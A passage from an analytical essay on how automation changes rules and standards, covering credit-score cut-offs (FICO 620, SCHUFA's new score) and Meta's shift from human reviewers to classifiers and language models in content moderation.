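A score of 620 then means odds of 40 to 1 that the borrower will repay. A lender that earns $250 on a repaid loan and loses $10,000 on a default breaks even at those odds, so it sets its cut-off at 620. An applicant with 620 points has a 2.4% chance of defaulting and gets the loan, while one with 619 has a 2.5% chance and doesn't. (All these figures are invented.) The lender would expect to lose only about $9 by lending to the applicant with 619. An interview might show that the applicant is a good risk, but it would probably cost more than $9.

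Creditworthiness is a standard, the score is a proxy for it, and the cut-off adds a threshold. The score describes a group of similar people. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency, says its older scores assigned each person to statistical groups of people with similar records. The model also has little data on the people a lender turns away, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid.

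### From character to record

In *Creditworthy* (2017), the historian Josh Lauer traced American credit reporting back to the 1840s, when agencies collected local opinion about merchants' habits, families and reputations. Department stores later employed credit managers who interviewed customers and judged their character along with their income and property. Credit bureaus kept files on how people paid their bills, and from the 1960s computers made those files much cheaper to store and search. A record of prompt payment gradually replaced a good reputation. Fair, Isaac and Company, founded in 1956, sold lenders statistical scorecards that a clerk could add up by hand.

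The older method gave credit managers wide discretion, which some used to refuse married women credit in their own names. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. The 1976 amendments let a lender consider age in an "empirically derived" credit system if it was statistically sound and did not count old age against elderly applicants. Lenders that relied on their staff's judgement had less freedom to use age.

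Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote to implement the act, defined such a system. A lender had to derive it by comparing creditworthy applicants with others, develop it for a legitimate business purpose, follow accepted statistical methods and check periodically that it still worked. Lenders did not have to adopt a scoring system, but those that did could point to a legal definition they had met. Lenders also had to give reasons for refusing credit, and these were easier to read off a scorecard than to reconstruct from an interview.

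Guidance for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, favoured ready-made, or generic, scores in particular. If a lender used one, examiners did not need more information about how the scoring system worked. A lender that built its own model might include facts such as wealth and education, which can improve predictions but are often correlated with race, sex or age.

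### Why 620?

The best-known cut-off in American mortgage lending was a FICO score of 620, on Fair, Isaac's scale of 300 to 850. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* traces it to research that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released in the 1990s, which linked about half of defaults to scores below 620. Congress created both companies, which buy mortgages from lenders. They bundle the loans and sell investors a share of the repayments, a process called *securitisation*. Other firms did the same with riskier, *subprime* mortgages.

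A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to investigate the borrower, because someone else will bear most of the loss if the borrower defaults. The buyer sees "hard" information, such as the credit score, but not the "soft" information a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. If loans to borrowers who score above 620 are easier to sell, lenders may therefore stop gathering soft information about those borrowers.

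A hypothetical example shows how economists could detect this. Suppose 1,000 people apply with scores just below 620 and another 1,000 with scores just above it, and 100 in each group would default if given a loan. The lender telephones the employers of the applicants below 620 and turns away 60 of the future defaulters along with 140 other people. It makes 800 loans to this group, and 40 of them (5%) default. It approves all 1,000 applicants above 620 without further checks, and 10% of them default, twice the rate among borrowers with lower scores.

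In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) looked for this pattern in US subprime mortgages securitised between 2001 and 2006. They concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little proof of income. Roughly twice as many of these loans had scores just above 620 as just below it, and those just above defaulted about 10 to 25% more often. An early version of the paper, quoted in Valdez's *Securitization Means Loss Of Information* (2009), associated a doubling in the volume of securitisation with about a 20% increase in defaults. The effect appeared only where Keys and colleagues thought soft information mattered.

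Changes in state law provided further evidence. Georgia and New Jersey passed rules against predatory lending that made subprime loans harder to securitise, then relaxed them after the industry protested. While the strict rules applied, the jump in lending at a credit score of 620 and the difference in defaults both shrank, and both returned after the rules were relaxed.

### The dispute over 620

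Bubb and Kaufman (2011) accepted that lending and defaults jumped at 620 but offered another explanation. Investigating applicants costs money, so a sensible lender investigates only the riskier ones, whether or not it means to sell the loans. They argued that lenders took the cut-off from the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which advised a closer look at borrowers with lower scores. Bubb and Kaufman's main evidence came from loans that met those companies' standards. Just above 620, more people got such loans and more of them defaulted, but lenders did not sell a larger share. If ease of sale had caused the lax screening, that share should have jumped too.

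Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis wrongly pooled loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private firms, and that the private market used the 620 rule only for low-documentation loans. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig used data on prime and subprime loans, including loans that banks had kept. They again found an effect in low-documentation subprime loans, and it concerned information that lenders did not report to investors. Bubb and Kaufman kept to their view in *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014).

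Both sides agree that lenders checked applicants with scores below 620 more closely than those above it. This point matters most for drift, because a number meant to summarise what a lender knew about a borrower came to determine how much more the lender would find out. Whether this did any harm depends on which side is right. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders were saving effort on applicants who were less likely to need checking, much as Denmark's guidance reserves caseworkers for unusual cases.

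### Models that missed the change

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied how prices and predictions changed for securitised subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. As securitisation grew, interest rates on new loans depended increasingly on hard information, chiefly the borrower's score and the *loan-to-value ratio* (the size of the loan relative to the price of the home). Lenders had a reason to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics, even when other facts pointed to a worse borrower.

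This undermined the statistical models that investors used to predict defaults. In 1998 a loan officer might have rejected an applicant with a score of 630 after hearing that his employer was about to close, so the people with that score who got loans were better risks than the score alone implied. A model fitted to those loans attributes their good record to the score. By 2006 fewer lenders were asking about the employer, and borrowers with the same score defaulted more often than the model predicted. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), an earlier version of the study, found that the model underpredicted defaults where soft information mattered.

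Falling house prices also caused defaults that a model fitted in better years would have missed, and default models have failed in periods with almost no private securitisation. So the model's failure alone is weak evidence that lenders had stopped asking questions. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence, because they were concentrated among borrowers whose hard information left out the most.

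The cost formula for rules and standards assumed that a rule's error cost per case stays the same however many cases the rule decides. In credit scoring, the errors seem to have grown as lenders came to rely on the score, because part of its apparent accuracy had come from the judgement it was replacing.

### Evidence that machines lend better

Credit scores look bad when judged by subprime lending before 2007, since lenders could pass their bad loans on to others. In a 2002 article in *Housing Policy Debate*, Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn found that Freddie Mac's underwriting software predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters did, and that the extra accuracy allowed higher approval rates, especially for applicants whom lenders had served badly. They were writing about their employer's product, but their logic is sound, because a lender that is better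 at telling risky borrowers from safe ones can accept more people for the same total losses.

*Rise of the Machines*, published in *Management Science*, reports a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest US car lenders. Loans underwritten by an algorithm made 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones, which counts against giving software the easy cases and leaving the hard ones to people. The gap was wider near underwriting thresholds where employees' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so some of the human errors may have come from incentives.

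The slides for *Rise of the Machines* list earlier findings for and against automation. Several studies found that automation speeds up mortgage applications and reduces discrimination, and one found that loan officers manipulate hard information to get applications approved. Another found that people can use subtler information when an applicant's credit file is thin.

### An experiment with a slider

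In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders get some discretion back. The lenders were 428 firms that supplied goods to other businesses and let them pay later. The average lender had more than 7,000 borrowers, far too many to assess individually each month, so the lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to score each borrower from 0 to 100 and recommend a credit limit.

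At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a new slider on their screens. It was set to the recommended limit, and they could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other lenders saw no change, and nobody knew there was an experiment.

Lenders already used discretion before the slider experiment. The amounts they lent differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, though some allowed no departures and others required a senior manager's approval. Many also required a credit report in the file for every loan. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report, so a lender could use its own judgement and still have the right paperwork.

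Lenders with the slider deviated from the recommendations 18% more than the other group. They lent about the same total but distributed it differently, making many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that was not repaid on time fell by 13% more than in the other group. The improvement came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For public companies and for private firms with social media accounts, discretion produced no measurable improvement.

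Discretion also made some results worse. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on borrowers who paid less reliably. That may have been deliberate, because their sales orders also grew much faster. The model was built only to predict late payment, but its users were also trying to win business.

Two months is a short time, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. But later work points in a similar direction. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that loan officers at a firm lending to small businesses increased the profit from an AI's recommendations more when they used more soft information, and less when their own incentives interfered. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports another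 field experiment, by Tian Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendation instead of accepting it.

These results can be reconciled with the car loan findings, because replacing judgement with a score loses most where the person judging knows something the score leaves out. A supplier deals with its customers repeatedly and learns things that no database contains, whereas an underwriter at a large car lender has probably never met the applicant.

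### Fannie Mae drops its minimum

Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the fixed minimum credit score of 620 for new applications that lenders submit to its software, Desktop Underwriter, from 16 November 2025. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) describe the replacement as a "minimum credit risk standard" based on the software's own assessment of the borrower's credit. A separate minimum of 720, for borrowers financing a second home or investment property who already had mortgages on many others, ended at the same time.

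Under the old rule, the software had to reject an applicant with a score of 615 even if she had large savings and wanted a small loan. Now it can weigh those facts together. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025) presents the change as a way to lend to more people with thin credit files, and notes that Freddie Mac had already made a similar change. Fannie Mae's change may not affect many loans. Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* (2025) reports that Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called it a "small or nothing deal for underwriting".

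This is close to Casey and Niblett's prediction that computers would make it practical to replace a single cut-off with a test that has many conditions. The stated purpose was to match Fannie Mae's minimum standards to how its software already assessed risk, so the organisation did change a rule to suit its software. But the new test is harder for people to use. A borrower could compare her score with 620 before she applied, and she can't do that with a threshold inside a model. Loans that people underwrite without the software's recommendation still have a minimum score.

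### Germany's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, a private company with records on about 68 million people, produces scores that can affect whether someone gets a loan, a flat or a mobile phone contract. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the score was decisive in what the lender then did (Heuking (2026)).

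A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had produced the result, and that a complicated formula alone would not be enough. Huertas (2026), in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, notes that SCHUFA describes its later reforms as voluntary, while commentators think the rulings made more transparency practically unavoidable.

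On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA launched a new score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data. Each criterion is worth a published number of points, and anyone can add them up. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the minimum and maximum points for each criterion. The table uses that list to score two invented people who have always paid their bills and whose records otherwise match.

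| Criterion | Settled homeowner | Recent mover |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest credit card | 81 (15 years or more) | 24 (no card) |
| Time at current address | 94 (20 years or more) | 0 (under seven months) |
| Credit checks by non-banks in the past year | 99 (none or one) | 0 (four or more) |
| Mortgage | 55 (yes) | 0 (no) |
| The other eight criteria | 660 | 660 |
| Total, out of 999 | 989 | 684 |

The mover could have triggered her four credit checks by switching electricity supplier and phone company and buying furniture on account. If she then gets her first credit card, her score falls by another 24 points. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card, because they pose no credit card risk, and none to people with a new card for the first six months. After a year she would have 23 points for the card, one fewer than without it.

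The criteria don't include income or savings. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, describes a man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts whose score was 695. Other people told advisers they felt they had to avoid changing supplier or opening a cheaper account to protect their scores. Like the French peasants taxed on their doors and windows, they were changing how they lived to suit a measurement. The federation chose striking complaints, so they don't show how common these problems are.

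SCHUFA maintains that the new score still predicts well. It expected 83% of people to stay in the same score class, 9% to move up and 8% to move down. It also now counts enquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing offers does less harm to a person's score. When SCHUFA described the transition, about a quarter of the companies that had used its older industry scores were using the new one, and it expected about half to do so by the end of 2026.

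The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) then added an exception to the right against automated decisions for credit scores that meet certain conditions. The law was adopted in April 2026, with a start date of 20 November. Like the Australian law on income apportionment, it gives an existing practice a firmer legal basis, but it also limits that practice. A score may not use a person's age, sex, name, social media data, bank transactions or address data, and people can contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide.

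The ban on address data seems to conflict with a criterion that awards up to 94 points for time at the current address, though the provision doesn't define address data. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, objected to a ban without exceptions. The same law revises lenders' duty to check creditworthiness and, according to iff (2026), a German institute for financial services, gives more weight to whether the borrower can afford the repayments. The twelve criteria don't include income, so a lender can't use them to determine this.

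### Software, resale or anti-discrimination law?

Lending criteria became more measurable as lending was automated, although clerks were adding up scorecards by hand before many lenders had computers. The documents seldom give automation as the reason for the change. Congress was concerned with discrimination, and the research behind the 620 score was about defaults. Fannie Mae's 2025 release notes come closest to naming the software as a motive, but they announced the end of a fixed cut-off.

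Lenders that sold their loans would have had reason to use scores even without software. An investor in another city can't interview thousands of borrowers and needs figures that mean the same thing for every loan. The research on 620 helps separate this cause from automation, because a lender presumably had the same computers for applicants at 619 and at 621. If Keys and colleagues are right, the difference in scrutiny came from how easily the lender could sell the loan, and technology mattered mainly because it made the score cheap to obtain. Bubb and Kaufman's account gives software a larger role, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac enforced their guidelines partly through their underwriting programs.

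Anti-discrimination law helps explain why American lenders wanted a system they could defend in court. It does less to explain why interest rates followed scores more closely between 1997 and 2006, two decades after Congress had written "empirically derived" into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The research also includes no experiment that automated underwriting at some lenders but not others and then tracked whether their criteria narrowed. *Rise of the Machines* randomised the underwriting but measured profits and defaults, not changes in lending criteria.

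The most likely cause of SCHUFA's new score is the law on explanations, along with the company's wish to look less secretive. Its computers could already handle 250 pieces of data, but the people being scored couldn't follow the calculation.

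## Content moderation: policies rewritten for reviewers, classifiers and language models

SCHUFA shortened its list of criteria so that people could follow their scores. Facebook gave a similar reason for adding detail to its hate speech rules, which were more than thirty times longer by the end of 2024 than in 2011. It relied mainly on human reviewers to enforce the rules at first, then added *classifiers*, models trained on labelled examples to sort content, and now increasingly uses language models. The timing of these changes in enforcement helps show which of them could have influenced the wording of the rules.

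### From 50 words to 1,600

Facebook began in 2004 without a clear policy on what people could post. It set up a moderation team in 2009 and published its first Community Standards in 2011. Keydar and colleagues tracked the length of the section on hate speech from then on. (Facebook's parent company, which also runs Instagram, has been called Meta since 2021.)

| Version | Words on hate speech | Enforcement at the time |
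|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 50 | Mainly human reviewers |
| May 2018 | About 300 | Reviewers, helped by classifiers since 2016 |
| End of 2024 | About 1,600 | Reviewers and better classifiers |
| After cuts in January 2025 | About 1,300 | The same, with Meta testing language models by May |

Most of the new words made the policy more like a rule. The 2011 version asked users to "grant each other mutual respect" and never defined hate speech. Meta now calls it *hateful conduct* and defines it as a direct attack on people, rather than on ideas or institutions, because of a listed characteristic such as race, caste or serious disease. The policy gives examples of banned comparisons, such as likening people to cockroaches or microbes, and sorts violations into two tiers of severity. It also exempts attacks on less than half of a group. A reviewer can apply that exemption by deciding whether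 a post attacks most members of a religion or only some, without judging how hateful the post is.

Some standards that require judgment remain. Under its *Community Standards* (2026), Meta may leave up a newsworthy post that breaks the rules, after weighing the public interest against the risk of harm. It also allows people to reclaim a slur, or to quote one to condemn it, if their intention is clear.

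Intention is hard to check, and at the end of 2024 Meta relied on users for much of that work. It required them to "clearly indicate their intent" when they reclaimed a slur, cursed at men or women after a break-up, or limited a breastfeeding group to women. This is a form of Scott's legibility, because users had to write so that a stranger could check their meaning. Keydar and colleagues quote a version of the policy from after the 2025 cuts, which keeps a similar condition for slurs but not for the other two cases.

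Meta also separates its rules by how easy they are to apply. Each policy lists what the company bans outright, then what it can act on only with more information or context. In the *Violence and Incitement* policy, the second list includes coded threats that don't spell out the method of violence. This rule is hard for people as well as software to apply, since neither can recognise a private code from the post alone.

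### Who the detail was for

Language models can't explain the growth up to 2024, because Meta announced only in May 2025 that it was testing them for enforcement. Classifiers are a more plausible cause. They learn from posts that people have labelled, and people using a vague policy will label similar posts differently. Precise definitions therefore improve the training data as well as reviewers' decisions.

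Facebook's stated reasons for lengthening its public rules concerned its users. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that people "rightfully want to know" what the company would take down. Monika Bickert, who ran the company's policy team, said that year's update explained the policies better without changing them. In April 2018 Facebook published the internal guidelines that its reviewers were already using. Some of the growth in the public text therefore came from disclosing existing rules, so its length exaggerates how much the rules changed. But the April 2018 disclosure can't account for the largest increase, which came after May of that year.

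Outsiders also asked for detail. Keydar and colleagues note that national and international regulation encourages platforms to write clear and detailed policies. After a case about a slur in Colombia, the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its moderation decisions, recommended that the company publish examples of banned slurs, including words that are harmful only in some contexts. Facebook agreed to do so.

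Facebook knew that applying the same rule to every group had drawbacks. Its slides for a policy meeting (Facebook, 2018) reported research in which people found "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross", though both broke its rules. Critics had also accused the company of ignoring social dynamics when it removed posts such as "men are scum", and staff were debating whether to treat gender differently from other characteristics. The policy was over-inclusive because of a commitment to equal treatment, and it was so years before language models enforced it.

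The 2025 cuts are harder to explain. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said its systems had become "increasingly complicated for us to enforce" and were removing too much legitimate speech. By his account, Meta simplified its rules because it couldn't apply the complicated ones reliably, which resembles drift. But the restrictions he singled out were on immigration and gender, and he objected that people could say things in Congress that they couldn't say on Facebook. The Intercept (2026) connects the changes to Zuckerberg's political turn towards Donald Trump. Politics seems to explain which rules Meta dropped better than difficulty of enforcement does.

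According to Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Meta also deleted its statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". Reviewers can follow a list of banned content without that sentence, but it stated a purpose that critics could judge the list against.

### Equal rules, unequal enforcement

The simplest automated moderation looks for banned words. Keydar and colleagues give the example of a slur for transgender people that is also a mechanic's term, so a word filter removes harmless posts about cars. The filter also misses banned words that users misspell.

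A classifier can use more of the post. People label many posts as violating or not, and the model learns which patterns go with each label. It then scores each new post, and the company chooses the score at which to remove a post or send it to a reviewer.

This works better for some rules than for others. A classifier can usually recognise nudity from the image alone, whereas whether a post is hate speech may depend on who is speaking or on a code word, such as "global bankers" used to mean Jews. In 2017 Facebook's software found only 24% of the hate speech the company removed, and by late 2020 it found about 95%. These percentages don't count hate speech that nobody found.

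In an invented example, a platform bans nudity and coded hate equally strictly, and users post 1,000 violating items of each kind. The platform sets each classifier so that 90% of its removals are correct. The nudity classifier catches 900 violations and wrongly removes 100 other posts, while the hate classifier catches only 200 and wrongly removes about 22. Catching 600 coded posts might mean wrongly removing 600 others, so that half of all removals were mistakes. A platform that wants to avoid complaints will probably keep the 90% setting, which leaves four-fifths of the coded hate online. Its practice would then have changed while its written rules stayed equally strict, so a reader of the policy could not notice the change.

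Even the ban on nudity has exceptions that depend on context. In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post that showed symptoms of breast cancer, although the company allowed nudity to raise awareness of the disease. The picture included the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese, but the software failed to detect them. Facebook restored the post after the Oversight Board took up the case, and the Board recommended that the company improve its detection of text in images. The Board discussed the case again in its 2024 paper on AI and automation in moderation.

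According to Keydar and colleagues, Facebook argued in one of the Board's earliest cases that it did not matter whether software had removed the post. It matters because, as with Colorado's benefits system, a fault in the software affects everyone in the same position, here every user who relies on a caption to explain a picture.

Classifiers can also lag behind the policy. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that relabelling old examples is often impractical when a company revises its guidelines. A model trained on those examples may keep enforcing the old rule. This gives the company a reason to leave the policy unchanged, even when a different rule would serve its purpose better.

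### Revising a policy until the model agrees

A language model can avoid this delay, because a company can put the current policy in the prompt along with the post. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how to use such a model to improve the policy as well:

1. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small number of examples according to it.
2. GPT-4 labels the same examples from the policy text, without access to the experts' answers.
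3. The experts examine the disagreements, ask the model for its reasoning and clarify the policy where it is ambiguous.
4. They repeat the previous two steps until they are satisfied with the policy.

The company can then enforce the policy with GPT-4, or use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model. OpenAI said this cut policy development from months to hours. It also hoped to spare moderators some of the distress of looking at harmful material all day.

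A hypothetical neighbourhood forum bans "selling prescription medicines". When a user offers a leftover inhaler for free, experts label the post a violation because unsupervised medicines are dangerous, but a model allows it because nobody is selling anything. The experts change "selling" to "selling or giving away". A new reviewer could easily have made the same mistake, so the model's error helped the experts fix a vague policy.

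Another user jokes, "For sale: one husband, comes with his own sleeping pills." The experts allow the post, but the model marks it as a violation. The experts could add an exception for jokes, though the model might still fail to recognise them. Or they could decide that jokes aren't worth the trouble, ban any offer that mentions a prescription drug, and change their own label to match. They would then agree with the model, but only because they had changed the policy to suit it, and the new rule would ban harmless posts that the old one allowed.

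Agreement between the model and the experts rises whether the experts clarify the policy or change it to suit the model, so agreement alone can't show which happened. Recording whether the experts changed their labels or only their wording would help. The company could also give the old and new policies to two groups of people who hadn't seen the examples. If the new wording helps people reach the experts' original answers, it is probably clearer. If it helps only the model, the experts may have written instructions that suit the model's quirks.

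A small set of examples adds to the problem. If the model matches the experts on 45 posts out of 50, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. Experts who keep revising the policy against the same 50 posts will also tend to fit it to those posts, so they need new posts for the final test. Keydar and colleagues warn that a language model's stated reasoning gives only an impression of explaining its decision, so experts who rely on it might rewrite a clause that had nothing to do with the error.

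OpenAI acknowledged that models can pick up biases in training and recommended that people monitor the results. It also wanted reviewers to spend the time they saved on difficult cases, which would be the most useful for improving a policy.

### Policies that people find hard to read

Dave Willner has worked on several stages of this history. He joined Facebook's original team of moderators, later led trust and safety at OpenAI, and received an acknowledgement in OpenAI's account of its procedure. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, gave six tips for writing policies that a language model could follow:

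- Format the policy with headings, lists and bold key terms.
- Put the most common categories first, which often means starting with what users may post.
- Tell the model to reason step by step.
- Define each important concept once and reuse the term.
- Split broad categories into narrow ones.
- Give examples of what each category excludes and includes, usually in that order.

Much of this would help human reviewers too. Willner and Chakrabarti found that if a policy didn't list the groups it protected, the model might fail to protect women or start protecting hobbyists. A list also makes it clear to human reviewers which groups the policy protects.

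Willner and Chakrabarti compared a policy to a series of sieves, in which a post that fits one category doesn't reach the next. They advised moving a category up the page if it was especially important not to miss, because this would bias the model towards using it. A company could therefore change which posts it removed by reordering its policy, without altering any definition, and someone comparing the two versions might think only the layout had changed.

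Willner and Chakrabarti admitted that these policies could be "quite onerous to write and maintain" and so repetitive that they were hard for people to read. Their own sample spells out at length what one category of hate speech excludes and includes, but it mistakenly lists an exclusion as the last item under "includes."

A company can deal with this by keeping one document for users and another for the model, so that it can simplify the public version without causing the model to misapply the rules. But it then has to keep the two consistent, and users can't check the version used to moderate their posts unless the company publishes it. In 2018 Facebook narrowed a similar gap by publishing its reviewers' guidelines.

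Willner and Chakrabarti also thought general-purpose models were too slow and expensive for most moderation in 2024. Two years later, Meta was using language models on a large scale.

### The Spotify experiment

Palla and colleagues at Spotify measured how much the presentation of a policy mattered. They gave the policy to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and asked it to choose a category for each of 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists. Moderators at a large music platform had helped label the requests. The study reports results for five kinds of violation, such as hate and self-harm, and for harmless requests.

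The researchers rewrote the policy in several styles but kept its meaning nearly the same. One version changed only the punctuation. Others were shorter, wordier, easier for human labellers, or organised into sections and bullet points. The structured version gave the highest accuracy and the wordy one the lowest. Putting the policy into different computer formats also changed the accuracy.

Averaged over five runs, the prompt with altered punctuation scored 78.90% and the concise prompt 78.97%, a difference of about seven requests in 10,000 that could easily be chance. Yet the two prompts performed differently within individual categories and gave different answers for some of the same requests. If one prompt wrongly blocks requests A and B and another wrongly blocks C and D, both make two mistakes, but a company that switches between them changes the result for four people. The company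 may not notice, because its accuracy score stays the same.

OpenAI had described the model's sensitivity to small differences in wording as an advantage because it let the model adapt at once when a policy changed. The Spotify results show a drawback: edits nobody intended as policy changes can also affect decisions. This is another way for practice to change while the public text stays the same. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a history of each prompt, with the reason for every edit, though they acknowledge that documenting every small change would be a burden.

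Palla and colleagues also warn that companies may come to prefer policies that language models process easily. Experts might reduce a complicated social question to a yes-or-no test, and platforms might converge on similar rules that ignore differences between communities. They compare this convergence with the effect of the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, which made local stations' programmes more alike. Their warning is close to the argument about drift, but they support it with reasoning and precedents, and their experiment doesn't measure it.

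One of their results counts against the warning, because adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, although results varied by category. A company that wanted GPT-4o-mini to perform well therefore had a reason to make its policy both tidier and more informative. To test the warning directly, researchers could write a simple and a context-dependent version of the same rule and compare the model's errors on each with those of trained reviewers. If the model did much worse than people on the context-dependent version, the company would have a reason to drop that version. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, so that reason may be weaker now than in 2024.

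### Meta replaces its reviewers

On 19 March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a gradual move to more advanced AI systems. Meta said it would change only how it enforces its Community Standards, which "aren't changing as a part of this shift". People would still write the policies, train and test the models, and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the same day that Meta would rely less on moderators from outside firms.

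In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta (heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026). Meta planned to raise the share to at least 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources thought the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, with savings in the billions of dollars. Meta denied this and pointed to better quality.

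In early tests, an AI system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, all of which an existing review team had missed. User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%. Recognising an impostor takes more than matching a name, so these results are evidence against the idea that software can enforce only the crudest part of a policy. However, none of the three examples concerned hate speech.

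In November Meta told the Guardian that its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Mistakes can fall on average while rising for some users. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers check 9,000 posts in major languages and 1,000 in smaller ones, and get 10% wrong in both groups, making 1,000 mistakes. A model that gets 8% wrong in the major languages and 15% in the smaller ones makes 720 + 150 = 870 mistakes on the same posts, which is 13% fewer overall but 50% more in the smaller languages. Meta employees did tell the Guardian that the systems had particular trouble with nuance outside English. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

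The employees also described "skeleton teams" and said users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but the count also depends on how many people know about the group and report to it. Meta rejected claims of political bias and said users could appeal.

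The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts Meta's enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, which means about nine in every hundred enforcement actions on Facebook were mistakes. These figures don't settle the dispute because they cover people, older classifiers and language models together.

Meta credits language models with one specific improvement, a fall in the share of Facebook views that included adult nudity or sexual activity, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Yet according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company was also about to start using AI to measure how common violations were. In the same document, Meta attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the samples. Some of the later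 fall on Facebook could also come from a change in measurement.

The models learned partly from decisions that human reviewers had made on appeals, according to heise online. This could preserve sensible exceptions that reviewers made but Meta never wrote down, as well as the reviewers' mistakes. As Meta employs fewer reviewers, it will have fewer new human decisions to teach the models about new slang or a revised rule.

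### Did the Community Standards stay the same?

The most easily compared parts of the text support Meta's statement. On 1 May 2026, Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy still opened with the definition that Keydar and colleagues quote from the version that followed the 2025 cuts. The introduction to the Community Standards didn't change in substance during the first part of August. But these passages are general, and a company adapting its policy to software would be more likely to change the detailed lists and exceptions.

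Meta did announce one such change on the same day as its statement. It planned to "streamline" its definition of Violence Inducing Entities, a category of groups it associates with violence. It would also remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when it appeared with "content-level threat signals".

This could be a rule for software, since a program can easily check whether a post contains both the word "antifa" and an item from a list of signals. But the announcement doesn't give automation as the reason, and The Intercept presents the change as part of Meta's accommodation with Trump and his supporters. The change is also compatible with the literal wording of Meta's statement, which promised only that the Community Standards wouldn't change as part of the move to AI.

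When The Intercept asked about the restrictions, a Meta spokesperson pointed to the report that announced them, which doesn't explain the signals. They might be specific words or pictures, or they might require a judgement about whether the post is really a threat. Until Meta explains them, users can't tell what they may write about antifa, and outsiders can't tell whether the new rule is easier for machines to enforce than the old one.

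## When officials may not override the result, and how errors go uncounted

Meta says that people will still decide appeals against disabled accounts. In Australia, officials still sign every decision about how much home care the government will fund for an older person. But on 1 November 2025 they lost the *override*, the power to replace the software's result in a particular case. The government removed it so that people with similar needs would get similar funding. But overrides also show an institution where its rule goes wrong. Without them, it may hear only from the few people who appeal.

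### How the tool sets a funding class

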